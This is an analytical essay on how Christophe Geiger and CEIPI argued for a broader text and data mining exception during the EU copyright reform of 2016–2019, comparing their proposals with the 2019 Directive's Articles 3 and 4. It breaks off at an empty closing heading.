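# Christophe Geiger and CEIPI on text and data mining in the EU copyright reform, 2016–2019

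## What did the European Commission propose in 2016, and how did Geiger and CEIPI respond?

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. It usually requires copying the material, and copyright gives authors control over copying. Whether TDM is legal therefore often depends on an exception, a rule that allows a use of a protected work without the rightholder's permission. On 14 September 2016, the European Commission proposed a Directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the 2016 proposal), which contained the first exception in EU law written specifically for TDM. After more than two years of negotiation, the proposal became Directive (EU) 2019/790 of 17 April 2019 (the 2019 Directive), which each member state then had to write into national law.

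Christophe Geiger, a law professor who then headed the Centre for International Intellectual Property Studies (CEIPI) in Strasbourg, followed the proposal from draft to law with two colleagues, Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko. They welcomed a mandatory exception for text and data mining but thought the Commission's version was too narrow. They mainly asked that anyone with lawful access to a work be free to mine it.

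### How mining works and which rights it engages

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko (2017), in *Opinion of the CEIPI on the European Commission's Proposal to Reform Copyright*, divide mining into three steps. The miner copies substantial quantities of material into a machine-readable format, extracts data from the copies, and recombines the data to identify patterns. The European Parliament's technical briefing, *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive* (2018), divides the process slightly differently, beginning with access to the content. According to both, copying or extracting without permission may be unlawful even when it is only preparation for the analysis.

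In recital 8 of its proposal, the Commission acknowledged that nobody needs permission to mine mere facts or data that copyright does not protect (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law). But facts are contained in articles, books and databases, and software normally has to copy these sources to extract them. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29, the EU's general copyright directive for the digital environment, gives authors the right to authorise or prohibit any reproduction of their works, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part.

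Copyright can also protect the selection and arrangement of a database, and a separate EU database right lets the maker object when someone extracts a substantial part of the contents. Geiger and his co-authors point to *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, a 2004 case in which the European Court of Justice treated the transfer of data from one medium to another as extraction. A miner who downloads a large part of a protected database can therefore infringe the database right even if every entry is merely a fact.

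A Danish dispute showed how small a copy can engage the reproduction right. Infopaq, a media-monitoring company, sold summaries of newspaper articles. According to the European Court of Justice in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), staff scanned newspaper pages, and software converted the images into text, deleted the images and searched the text for customers' keywords. The software stored each keyword it found with the five words on either side, then deleted the text file. Infopaq printed the resulting 11-word extracts. The Danish newspaper publishers' association objected that this process required consent.

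The European Court of Justice held that copying 11 consecutive words can amount to reproduction in part if they express the author's own intellectual creation, and it left the Danish court to decide whether Infopaq's extracts met that test. The ruling set no word count above which copying infringes. It matters for miners because even a short extract can be protected, and most mining projects copy thousands of whole articles. In the Opinion, Geiger and colleagues conclude that only tools that copy a few words, or that crawl through data and process each item separately, could escape potential liability.

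The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich (2017) objected that the Commission wrongly implied that mining is in itself relevant to copyright. It also found recital 8 too broad, especially for users who already have lawful access. The CEIPI authors accepted that the copying raises a legal problem, but they saw a related danger in a narrow exception, because courts might conclude that rightholders can forbid any mining it did not cover.

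### The exceptions available before the reform

Miners could already invoke Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/29, which exempts temporary copies and which every member state had to adopt. A copy must meet all of the article's conditions to qualify. It must be transient or incidental, and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable a network transmission or a lawful use of the work, and it must have no independent economic significance.

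Infopaq relied on this exception too. The European Court of Justice held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the process then deletes it without human intervention. A paper printout does not meet that test, and the Court concluded that Infopaq could not carry out the process without the rightholders' consent. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Denmark Infopaq case finally decided after eight years* (2013) reports that the other three parts of the process were later found to satisfy Article 5(1), even though people took part in them.

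So some mining was lawful before any reform, provided the software made a copy, analysed it and then deleted it. A team that kept its texts to check or repeat an analysis was in a weaker position. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition thought that TDM usually needs more than a temporary copy. Geiger and colleagues reported repeated doubts about whether mining copies are transient and lack independent economic significance.

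Article 5(3)(a) of the same directive offered an optional exception for use solely for illustration for teaching or scientific research, provided that the user named the source where possible and that the use went no further than its non-commercial purpose justified. The IPKat's *An EU text and data mining exception* (2017) recounts that the United Kingdom built on this exception in 2014 by allowing anyone with lawful access to carry out mining, for non-commercial research only. France legislated in October 2016 and Germany in 2017. According to Geiger (2021), in *The Missing Goal-Scorers in the Artificial Intelligence Team*, the French law required a lawful source and the German law did not. A research project spanning several countries thus had to satisfy several sets of rules.

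Contracts made matters worse. A university might pay for a journal subscription whose licence ruled out mining, and a project that drew on many publishers had to negotiate with each of them. The Commission's impact assessment, which the Opinion quotes, found that researchers faced "legal uncertainty" about mining content they could already lawfully read.

### Article 3 of the 2016 proposal

The European Commission weighed four options for TDM. One was self-regulation by industry. The other three were mandatory exceptions: one for non-commercial scientific research only, one that also covered commercial research but restricted who could benefit, and one with no restriction on beneficiaries. The Commission chose the second of these exceptions as the most proportionate. It had passed over an exception open to everyone a year before the CEIPI authors asked for one.

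Article 3 would have required member states to let research organisations copy works and extract data for text and data mining in scientific research, provided they had lawful access to the material. The exception covered the reproduction right, copyright in databases, the database right and a new right for press publishers that the Commission proposed in the same draft. CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data, reproduces the article in full in its commentary *EC's Proposal for the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*.

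Article 2 defined the beneficiaries, research organisations, as universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal was scientific research, alone or together with teaching. They also had to be non-profit, reinvest all their profits in their research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. A body did not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it had preferential access to its results. Recital 10 said that research organisations should keep the benefit of the exception in public-private partnerships, but did not explain what the private partner could do. The CEIPI authors' main complaint was that the exception did not cover start-ups, journalists and unaffiliated researchers.

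The mining also had to serve scientific research, but the proposal went further than the British law by allowing that research to be commercial. Geiger and colleagues approved of the commercial scope but questioned the need to name a purpose at all. They imagined a public university whose database licence covered only educational purposes, and asked whether it would have to pay again to mine the same database for research. They thought it probably would not, because the proposal overrode contrary contract terms, but they feared that the doubt alone could deter a project. Since the exception already applied only to research organisations, they suggested removing the purpose restriction.

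The Commission did not define lawful access. Recital 9 gave subscriptions and open access licences as examples, but CLARIN found it unclear whether material that is free to read online but carries no licence for reuse would qualify. The CEIPI authors recommended that, if the Commission meant the same thing as "lawful use" in Directive 2001/29, it should keep that term, which the directive defined as use that the rightholder authorises or the law does not restrict. They also objected to the lawful access requirement itself, because a publisher could refuse access or raise its price.

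Article 3(2) made any contract term contrary to the exception unenforceable. The authors praised this rule and considered it necessary, because publishers could otherwise ban mining in their standard licences and make the exception useless in practice.

Article 3(3) still allowed rightholders to protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that hosted their works, but only as far as necessary for that aim. Article 3(4) required member states to encourage agreed best practices. European research organisations feared that publishers would use security measures to block miners, whose mass downloads can strain a server. Recital 12 stated that the measures "should not undermine the effective application of the exception", and the CEIPI authors wanted those words in the article itself. They drew a comparison with EU rules on internet traffic, which allow telecom operators to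 manage traffic only on limited grounds, such as preventing congestion.

Geiger and colleagues were more worried about technical protection measures, the digital locks that control access to a work or copying of it. Article 6 of the proposal extended existing EU rules on these locks to the new exceptions. Under those rules, a rightholder may have to give users the means to benefit from an exception, but users who do not receive them still may not break the lock. A publisher that could no longer forbid mining by contract could therefore still obstruct it with software. The Commission wrote in recital 7 that locks should not prevent people from enjoying the exceptions, but it left the remedy first to voluntary steps by rightholders and then to member states. Geiger and colleagues asked for a clear rule in the text, with an effective way for users to have the locks removed. Article 6 also applied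 the three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder.

Article 4 of the 2016 proposal concerned digital teaching, not the general TDM exception that became Article 4 of the 2019 Directive. According to the copyright scholars Margoni and Kretschmer, that exception entered the text late, after a proposal by the Dutch delegation. When the CEIPI authors called in 2017 for the deletion of Article 4(2), they meant the provision that allowed member states to switch off the teaching exception wherever adequate licences were easily available. They called it a "voluntary opt out scheme", which is unrelated to the opt-out for rightholders in the final law. Their chapter on teaching is headed "Text and Data Mining", evidently by mistake.

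### CEIPI and the sequence of papers

CEIPI, part of the University of Strasbourg, teaches and researches intellectual property and regularly publishes opinions on European legislation. In 2017 Geiger was its director general and ran its research department, Frosio was a senior researcher and lecturer, and Bulayenko was a researcher and doctoral candidate.

The institute supported a TDM exception before the Commission published its draft. In July 2015 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on Directive 2001/29, and six CEIPI researchers, including Geiger and Bulayenko, published a reaction. They backed a TDM exception to narrow the gap with jurisdictions where rightholders appeared to have no control over mining. They also favoured an open clause, a limited general exception for uses that the fixed list of exceptions does not cover.

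The 2017 Opinion was CEIPI's second position paper on the reform, after one that opposed the new right for press publishers. It assessed the proposed exceptions for mining, teaching and the preservation of cultural heritage together. Frosio announced the Opinion that October in *CEIPI Opinion on Copyright Limitations' Reform in the European Digital Single Market*, and singled out only one change to the TDM exception, its extension to everyone with lawful access.

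Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko then wrote a 29-page analysis of Article 3 for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive* (2018). It covers the article's positive and negative effects, possible improvements and the advantages of an open clause. The analysis was a contribution to a workshop on TDM in Brussels on 22 February 2018, more than a year before the Directive passed, and all three took part (CEIPI, *Publication of the In-depth analysis drafted by Christophe Geiger, Giancarlo Frosio*). According to *Study published on the legal aspects of Copyright Directive* (2018), a notice from the British copyright research centre CREATe, the analysis recommends a specific, mandatory exception that reaches beyond research organisations.

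Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko continued the argument in two further publications in 2018. In *Text and Data Mining in the Proposed Copyright Reform*, written for legal scholars and published in the journal *IIC* (volume 49, pages 814–844), they examined at which stage mining affects intellectual property rights and whether existing exceptions apply, and recommended a more ambitious reform. Their chapter on industry and artificial intelligence, *Crafting a Text and Data Mining Exception for Machine Learning*, appeared in a volume that grew out of a May 2017 conference on intellectual property and digitalisation, according to infojustice's *CEIPI/ICTSD Publications Series, Issue 5*. They urged policymakers to broaden the exception significantly so that European companies could safely develop machine learning and neural networks.

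After the Directive passed, Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko (2019) assessed its Articles 3 and 4 in the chapter *Text and Data Mining*. They wrote that the legislature had broadened the scope "following our previous suggestions", but that the final text still kept researchers and start-ups from using the full potential of data.

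## Why did Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko want mining opened beyond research organisations?

In the 2017 Opinion, Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko argued on principle that anyone with lawful access should be allowed to mine text and data. They also pointed to the people the Commission's exception left out. Geiger later added a human rights argument.

### Does a right to read imply a right to mine?

Geiger and colleagues wrote that "the right to read should be the right to mine". They borrowed the slogan from advocates of open research, including the chemist Peter Murray-Rust and the international library federation IFLA. It means that someone who may lawfully read a text should also be able to analyse it by computer without asking or paying again. Geiger and colleagues called this a widespread assumption and defended it only briefly.

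It needs a defence because the law treats reading and copying differently. Borrowing a library book lets someone read all of it but doesn't give them the right to copy all of it. Even reading on a screen depends on a copyright exception. In *Public Relations Consultants Association* (2014), which Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko cite, the European Court of Justice held that the copies a computer makes on screen and in its cache while someone reads a website are lawful temporary copies. Miners who keep their copies cannot rely on the same exception.

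The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition argued more fully that automated analysis is now a normal use of digital text, just as reading is the normal use of a printed book. It drew an analogy with Directive 2009/24, the EU's software directive. Because running a program requires copying it, the directive lets a lawful user make the necessary copies, and also study and test the program to work out the ideas behind it. The institute thought that a publisher who grants access to a text should likewise expect the user to mine it.

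The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in its *General Opinion on the EU Copyright Reform Package* (2017). It argued that copyright exists to control the exploitation of works, and that miners do not use works "as works". For example, software that counts how often two proteins appear together in thousands of articles does not give anyone a substitute for reading those articles. In its view, requiring a licence for such copying discourages research without giving authors more reason to write.

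These are arguments for changing the law. A freedom to read does not by itself imply a freedom to copy. Whether the law should allow the copying depends largely on how much rightholders would lose from it. If a miner has paid for access and passes no copies on, the main loss is the fee the rightholder could have charged for mining. The Commission and the publishers thought this fee deserved protection.

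### The people and companies left out

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko found the exclusion of unaffiliated researchers "hardly understandable", since these researchers may work in the same way as those at a university. If an independent scientist and a university employee ran the same program on the same articles for the same purpose, the exception would cover only the employee.

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko gave journalists less attention in 2017. In a footnote, they criticised the Commission for not considering whether to add other defined groups to the exception. They suggested that automated analysis could help news organisations cut costs and counter false news.

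They were more concerned about start-ups, whose opportunities they thought the proposal might "cripple". The IPKat gives two examples of small European firms that developed mining tools: Treemetrics, an Irish forest management platform, and XDiscovery, an Italian search engine that maps connections between topics. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, warned that the narrow exception would put many European data analysis providers out of business.

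The Bundesrat's warning was plausible even though the proposal did not repeal any existing permission. Many firms worked in a legal grey area, which courts might resolve against them once the law named only research organisations. Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko had little evidence of how many firms this would affect. They cited a 2011 McKinsey report that put the potential value of better data use in Europe at hundreds of billions, but that figure concerned big data in general rather than a copyright exception.

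The Commission expected small firms to benefit indirectly, as partners of research organisations. Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko doubted this and quoted the industry group Allied for Startups, which called such partnerships "time intensive and nearly impossible to handle for small teams". A start-up would have to find a willing university and negotiate a contract before it could test an idea.

Caspers (2016), in *The Commission's proposed TDM exception*, feared that many partnerships would not qualify. The private partner in a joint project commonly receives the intellectual property, and Caspers thought this might count as the preferential access that disqualified a research organisation. But Article 2 disqualified an organisation only if the company also had decisive influence over it. An ordinary contract with a large university would probably not give a company that much influence, but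 a jointly owned institute might be at risk.

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko also expected the reform to raise costs for the miners it left out. A company that mined news sites would have needed permission under copyright, the database right and the proposed press publishers' right, which covered online uses of press publications.

It is uncertain how much this would have added to the burden on miners. The European Copyright Society observed that most newspaper publishers already hold rights in their journalists' articles, so a miner could often have obtained both permissions from the same publisher. The extra burden would have been greater where, for example, a freelance journalist had kept the copyright, because the miner would have had to approach both the journalist and the publisher.

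### The "scientific research" purpose

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko separately objected to the scientific research condition, based on the example of a university whose database licence covers only education. The outcome depends on what "lawful access" means. If it means access for the purpose named in the licence, the university has none for research and must pay again. If any lawful access is enough, as the authors thought more likely, the exception applies and overrides the licence.

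Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko proposed dropping the purpose condition because the exception already covered only research organisations. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with their main request, which was to remove that limit. Without either restriction, anyone with lawful access could mine for any reason, including advertising or market research. They did not say whether they would keep a purpose condition if everyone could benefit from the exception, but their complaint that the condition ignored many possible applications of mining suggests that they would not.

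The Commission had not assessed an exception that broad. Caspers notes that even the widest option in its impact assessment covered only mining for scientific research.

Some critics, including the European Copyright Society and Zeybek (2018) in *Text and Data Mining in the Proposed Directive*, described the proposal as limited to non-commercial research. Geiger and colleagues instead read it as covering both commercial and non-commercial uses by research organisations.

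The draft text supports Geiger and his co-authors. Article 3(1) required "scientific research" but did not mention a non-commercial purpose, whereas Article 4, on teaching, allowed use only "to the extent justified by the non-commercial purpose to be achieved". The Commission had also considered and rejected an exception limited to non-commercial mining.

The confusion probably arose because most of the beneficiaries were non-profit bodies. A university could mine for a project that later produced a commercial drug, but a drug company could not rely on the exception for the same work. Caspers added, however, that the exception could become non-commercial in practice if courts excluded most partnerships with companies.

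### The comparison with American and British law

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko's main foreign example was the United States, and they began with *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 Supreme Court case. Selden had published a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank forms for using it. The Court held that copyright in the book did not give him control of the system, and that others could use the forms where the system required them.

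American courts later applied this reasoning to people who copied software to study how it worked. Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko extended it to mining, where copying is a necessary step towards the lawful use of unprotected facts. They thought similar arguments could work in EU law, despite uncertainty about its existing exceptions.

They also cited two appeal court rulings on fair use, an American defence in which judges weigh factors such as the purpose of a use and its effect on the market. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the court allowed a group of university libraries to keep scans of whole books in a searchable database. Searches showed which pages contained a term but did not display the text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the same court allowed Google to scan millions of books, make them searchable and display snippets.

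In the Opinion, Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko describe the Google ruling as approval for mining "the entire corpus of human knowledge". This is too broad, because the judges ruled only on the search and snippet functions of Google's service, though they mentioned text mining as a kind of research that the search tool made possible. The case still supports the Opinion's argument, because the defendant was a for-profit company. Samuelson (2018), in *The EU's Controversial Digital Single Market Directive*, stresses that the ruling did not limit mining to scientific research. She adds that Japan also allowed mining regardless of the miner's status.

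In the Opinion, Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko warned that a fair use rule on its own would be unpredictable and would favour economically stronger companies. Judges decide each fair use case on its facts, so a small firm may not know whether its copying is lawful until someone sues. They therefore wanted European miners to have a freedom similar to that under fair use, but through a specific exception.

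British law was closer than the Commission's proposal to what Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko wanted. The 2014 British exception let anyone mine for non-commercial research, including scholars with no affiliation, and they used it to show that the Commission did not need to require membership of an institution. But it did not cover a start-up developing a product. The Commission's proposal allowed commercial research, but only by research organisations, so neither text was a precedent for opening commercial mining to all companies.

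### The right to research

In 2017, Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko mentioned freedom of expression and the right to information mainly to justify a more flexible list of exceptions. Geiger made the human rights case for mining more fully in his 2021 article, which he wrote alone after the Directive had passed.

He begins with the right to information, which he divides into a passive freedom to receive information and an active right to search for it in existing sources. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". He derives a right to research from the active right and argues that in a digital environment this must include the lawful use of mining. He also relies on Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which scientific research "shall be free of constraint".

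Geiger cites the Panama Papers as an example, the investigation that exposed tax evasion by politicians, billionaires and athletes. Reporters used software to search more than a million documents, too many for any team to read in a reasonable time. The 2016 exception would not have covered them, because journalists usually work for private companies.

The example shows how much journalism can depend on mining, but it is weaker evidence about copyright. The reporters published their findings in April 2016, before the Commission proposed any exception. They also worked from leaked documents, so a rule that required lawful access might not have protected them even if it had covered journalists.

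The legal argument also has a gap, because the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter protect the freedom to "receive and impart" information but omit the word "seek". In Europe, an active right to search therefore depends on interpretation of these texts. The Charter also protects intellectual property, so a court would have to balance the two rights. Geiger's argument is most persuasive against treating institutions and individuals differently, because freedom of information belongs to everyone.

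### The Commission's and the publishers' reasons

The Commission wanted to help researchers without disturbing a market it believed was working. It rejected an exception limited to non-commercial mining because universities often cannot tell at the start whether a project will have a commercial result. About a third of the consortia in an earlier EU research programme included a for-profit company. The Commission instead limited who could use the exception, hoping to let universities work with industry without classifying each project as commercial or non-commercial.

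The Commission had also found the clearest evidence of a problem at universities. By one estimate, a large British research university could spend up to £500,000 a year checking licences. Companies that carried out scientific research had generally not complained about mining licences or asked the Commission to act. The Commission concluded that an exception for everyone would cost publishers much more while giving universities little extra benefit.

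Publishers opposed any new exception, saying it would make piracy easier and deprive them of future business. They objected most strongly to including companies, because drug and life-science firms already paid for mining rights. Two large scientific publishers together had 302 such licences, and the industry expected the European market for commercial mining to exceed €56 million by 2019. Publishers often sold these rights together with services such as cleaned and formatted data. In 2013 they had promised to include non-commercial mining in university subscriptions at no extra charge.

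This was a reasonable case for caution about large drug companies, but it did not justify every exclusion. An unaffiliated researcher was not part of the commercial market that the publishers described. The Bundesrat and Allied for Startups were worried about data analysis firms, but the Commission did not examine the effect on these firms in detail because it assumed that its options would not affect them directly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary on the final law, most content owners have no incentive to ban mining or charge for it. The proposal still required companies to seek permission from all of them.

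The licensing argument is also partly circular. Publishers could charge for mining partly because the law appeared to require their consent, so the fees alone do not show that it should. Publishers who had built a business on such licences would still have lost income. That loss is also relevant to the three-step test, under which an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Writing on The IPKat, the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati saw no particular legal reason to exclude any group so long as an exception met that test. Whether an exception for everyone would have met it depends on whether selling mining licences counts as normal exploitation. The European Copyright Society thought that mining had no effect on the market for works, while the Commission treated commercial licences as an established part of that market.

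### What other critics proposed

Many academics agreed with Geiger and his colleagues that the exception should extend beyond research organisations, but they differed on how. Rosati wanted more beneficiaries within the existing system of exceptions. According to the European Parliament's 2018 technical briefing, a narrow exception could stifle innovation by businesses as well as research organisations. Samuelson, who concentrated on competition, feared that start-ups would not obtain licences on reasonable terms, and that companies and talented researchers would move to countries with freer rules.

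The European Copyright Society wanted to permit mining for any purpose, preferably by removing it from the reproduction right. This went further than Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko's request for an exception. Under an exception, copying remains an infringement unless the miner meets the conditions. If the reproduction right did not cover mining copies, miners would need no licence, and nobody could infer from a list of beneficiaries that everyone else needs permission.

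The Max Planck Institute also preferred that rightholders have no control over mining by anyone with lawful access. It expected publishers to keep earning money from companies, because many companies would rather buy well-prepared data than convert thousands of files themselves. For research organisations that could not afford the subscriptions, it proposed that publishers who sell mainly to researchers should have to supply datasets usable only for mining, in return for a reasonable payment.

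## How much of what they asked for is in the 2019 Directive?

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko got part of what they asked for. The 2016 proposal had one exception for mining, and the final law, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), has two. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out.

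| Subject | Asked in 2017–2018 | Enacted in 2019 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory exception | An exception that every member state must adopt | Articles 3 and 4 are both mandatory | Granted |
| Beneficiaries | Anyone with lawful access | Article 3: research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4: anyone, subject to the opt-out | Partly granted |
| Purpose | No restriction to scientific research | Restriction in Article 3, none in Article 4 | Partly granted |
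| Lawful access | A clear meaning, preferably through the existing term "lawful use" | No definition in the articles; examples in recital 14 | Partly granted |
| Contractual override | Protection for every exception that may cover mining | Protection for Article 3 only | Partly granted |
| Technical protection measures | A plain rule that digital locks cannot prevent mining, and an effective way to have them removed | The older rules on locks | Refused |
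| Network security measures | A rule in the article itself against measures that undermine the exception | The rule remains in a recital | Refused |
| Partnerships with firms | No specific change, but criticism that start-ups could rarely use them | Research organisations may use a private partner's tools | Partly granted |
| Open clause | A flexible exception for uses that the list does not foresee | None | Refused |

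### Beneficiaries, purpose and partnerships

Article 4 covers the start-ups, journalists and unaffiliated researchers whom the Commission had left out, whether or not they are doing scientific research. However, a publisher can opt out of Article 4, though not Article 3, so it can stop an independent scientist from mining articles that a university employee may still mine.

The cultural heritage institutions added to Article 3 are mainly libraries, museums and archives. The CEIPI authors had been more worried about another group, but in 2021 Geiger listed the addition of these institutions among the changes that followed criticism of the draft.

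Geiger also welcomed a change that the 2017 Opinion had not requested. Article 3(2) lets institutions keep their copies for scientific research, including to verify results, if they store them securely. He pointed out that research takes time and that a team needs to return to its sources without copying them all again.

Article 3 does not cover computer programs, while Article 4 does, as Szkalej notes in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* (*GRUR International*, 2025). A university team that mines program code may therefore have to respect an opt-out that would not affect its work on journal articles.

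Under recital 11, a research organisation may rely on a private partner to carry out the mining, including with the partner's technology. This is clearer than the 2016 draft, but the research organisation remains the beneficiary. A start-up can supply the software for a university's project, but it cannot use Article 3 for a project of its own. It is unclear how far the private partner may use the results.

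### Lawful access

Both exceptions require lawful access. Geiger and colleagues feared that publishers would refuse access, and that they would include the value of mining in their subscription fees because only subscribers would be able to mine.

A comprehensive project may need dozens of databases, and few institutions can afford them all. Geiger and his colleagues therefore expected the condition to favour rich universities over poor ones and to widen the scientific divide between member states. Most researchers would have to choose their material by price, which would lower the quality of their results.

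This objection is in tension with the authors' main request, an exception for anyone with lawful access, because a wider group of beneficiaries would not have helped a university that could not pay for the subscription. The Max Planck Institute's proposal for mining-only datasets addressed that problem directly, but the Opinion offered no comparable solution.

Recital 14 partly defines "lawful access". The term covers access through subscriptions, open access policies and "other lawful means", and it extends to people attached to the institution. It also covers content that is freely available online, which resolves CLARIN's question about web pages that anyone can read but carry no licence for reuse.

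A page that is free to read may still be an unauthorised copy, however, and a project that collects millions of pages cannot check each one. In *Mine your own business*, a policy brief from a student-run lab at the University of Amsterdam, de Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) suggest that institutions should be free to mine anything that is not obviously illegal. That would be workable, but the recital does not go that far.

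Recital 14 also did not address the price or terms of a subscription. Szkalej calls this a paradox, because an exception is supposed to make permission unnecessary, yet researchers must first get permission to access the material. For example, if a Swedish university buys a subscription that allows access only from Sweden, its research partners in the Netherlands may have to travel to Sweden or buy their own subscription, which may not contain the same data.

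### Contracts, digital locks and security measures

The Commission's draft already prevented contracts from overriding its mining exception. The CEIPI authors wanted the same protection for any other exception that might cover mining, including the one for temporary copies. Article 7(1) of the Directive makes contract terms contrary to Article 3 unenforceable but does not mention Article 4, so a university can ignore a licence term that forbids mining for research, while a company that signs the same licence has to obey it.

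Even for universities, the protection is weaker than it looks. According to Szkalej, "unenforceable" means only that a court will not apply a contract term that bans mining. A publisher pays no fine for including the term, and a cautious librarian may follow it anyway. If the contract instead doesn't mention mining and only allows users to view articles in a browser, there is no ban for a court to set aside. A ban might also survive if the contract is governed by the law of a country outside the European Economic Area.

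Article 7(2) keeps the draft's rules on digital locks and applies them to both mining exceptions. Users may get help from the member state but still may not break a lock themselves.

Article 7(2) does leave out one restriction in the older directive, which stops states from helping users of works supplied online under a contract. The omission is valuable for researchers, because universities get most of their journals under such contracts. But the Commission had already left the restriction out in 2016, so the authors gained nothing on locks from the negotiations. In 2021 Geiger still considered the rules "cryptic" and their application uncertain.

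Article 7(2) keeps the three-step test for both exceptions. Szkalej suggests that publishers could use the test to defend restrictions on access. They might argue that selling different subscriptions in different countries is part of their business, and that a broad reading of lawful access would unreasonably harm it.

The European Union adopted the Commission's wording on network security unchanged. The safeguard the authors wanted in the article itself is still only in a recital, now recital 16, which can guide a court but is not binding by itself.

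The difference matters because many obstacles to mining can also be described as security. A publisher might limit the number of requests per hour, require users to solve a CAPTCHA, or log them out after a short time. Szkalej adds that if a court treats such a measure as security rather than as a digital lock, researchers may be unable to use the procedure for getting help with locks.

### The open clause

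The most ambitious request was for an open clause covering unlisted uses of any kind, not just mining, if an important public interest or a fundamental right, such as freedom of expression, justified them.

They thought a list alone adapts too slowly. The list in Directive 2001/29, for example, did not mention mining, and the EU did not add a specific exception until 2019. With an open clause, a court could have considered whether to allow a mining project in the meantime.

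But the authors did not want to replace the list with fair use, because they doubted its predictability. Under their combined system, a teacher or librarian could rely on a listed exception without going to court, and only new uses would depend on a judge. The outcome for those uses would still have some of the uncertainty of fair use, and courts in different member states might disagree. The authors accepted these drawbacks in return for flexibility.

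The 2019 Directive contains no clause that lets courts allow uses outside the list of exceptions. CEIPI had suggested in 2015 basing such a clause on the three-step test, so that a court could allow an unlisted use that passed the test. In the Directive, the test only restricts exceptions that are already on the list. Article 25 lets member states keep or adopt broader exceptions if they are compatible with the older directives, but it does not give courts this power.

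### A start-up with a news subscription

Suppose a start-up subscribes to a newspaper's online archive and wants to copy ten years of articles, analyse them to predict shortages of building materials, and sell the forecasts to construction firms. It will not publish the articles, but it needs to keep its copies for several months while it tests its software. The subscription contract forbids text and data mining.

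Under the 2016 proposal, the start-up would not have counted as a research organisation, so Article 3 would not have applied. Because it keeps its copies, it could not have relied on the exception for temporary copies either. It would have needed permission under copyright, probably under the database right, and under the new press publishers' right for recent articles. It could have joined a university's research project, but a commercial forecasting service would have been hard to present as the university's own research.

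The authors' version would have let the start-up go ahead. Its subscription would have counted as lawful access, the ban on mining would have been unenforceable, and the newspaper could not have used a digital lock to stop the mining. The newspaper could still have charged a high price for the archive or refused to sell the start-up a subscription.

Article 4 of the 2019 Directive covers the project in principle. It allows mining for commercial purposes, and the start-up may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception also applies to the database right and the press publishers' right. But Article 7(1) does not protect the start-up against its contract, and rightholders can opt out by contract, among other ways. The start-up therefore needs the newspaper's permission, as it would have under the 2016 proposal. If the contract did not mention mining and the newspaper had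 not opted out in any other way, the start-up could proceed without asking.

A university with the same subscription could ignore the ban if it mined the archive for scientific research.

### How the text changed, and who changed it

The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, first drafted the general exception. On 23 April 2018 the Council's Presidency, the member state chairing the negotiations, circulated a revised text. According to this note, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2018), "many delegations" had asked for an additional mining exception, Article 3a. National officials had discussed the article on 16 April, so it was in the draft by then.

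Article 3a was much weaker than the later Article 4. Member states could choose whether to adopt it, and it covered only temporary copies that miners did not keep after mining. It already let rightholders opt out. Some delegations wanted to narrow it further, for example to works freely available online, but most disagreed.

The amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 12 September 2018 also contained an optional Article 3a with an opt-out. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council made the exception mandatory in their agreement of 13 February 2019, and it became Article 4. This was the most important improvement for companies after April 2018, since they no longer depended on each government choosing to adopt the exception.

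In 2019, Geiger and colleagues stated that this broadening followed their suggestions. This is accurate if they meant that the law moved in the direction they had recommended, but it is much harder to show that their suggestions caused the change.

CEIPI's work came early enough to have influenced the Directive. CEIPI published the Opinion in October 2017, and the authors presented their analysis at the Parliament's workshop in February 2018, about two months before the Council officials' meeting. But Margoni and Kretschmer trace the general exception to a proposal by the Dutch delegation, and the Presidency credited delegations without mentioning any academic work.

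The Presidency's stated reason for Article 3a also differed from Geiger and CEIPI's argument. The Council wanted to help miners who were unsure whether their temporary copies met every condition of the existing exception. It did not adopt the principle that anyone who may read a text may also mine it, and it wanted rightholders to still be able to sell mining licences.

Many others had made the same demand before the Opinion appeared. The library federation IFLA supported a right to mine in 2013. In January 2017 four European associations of universities and research libraries (EUA, CESAER, LERU and LIBER) set out the same principle in a joint statement, and the European Copyright Society called for a broader exception two weeks later. The Bundesrat and Allied for Startups had also warned about the effect on companies.

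In 2021 Geiger attributed three changes (the new beneficiaries, the stored copies and the second exception) to widespread criticism during the parliamentary phase, and cited other critics alongside himself and his co-authors. All three were already in the Council's text in April 2018, before the Parliament's vote. Criticism in Parliament may have reached the governments before then, but the Council deserves at least equal credit for the changes. Geiger and his co-authors were probably one part of a broad campaign, and the final compromise gave them less than they had asked for.

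### How Article 3 has worked since

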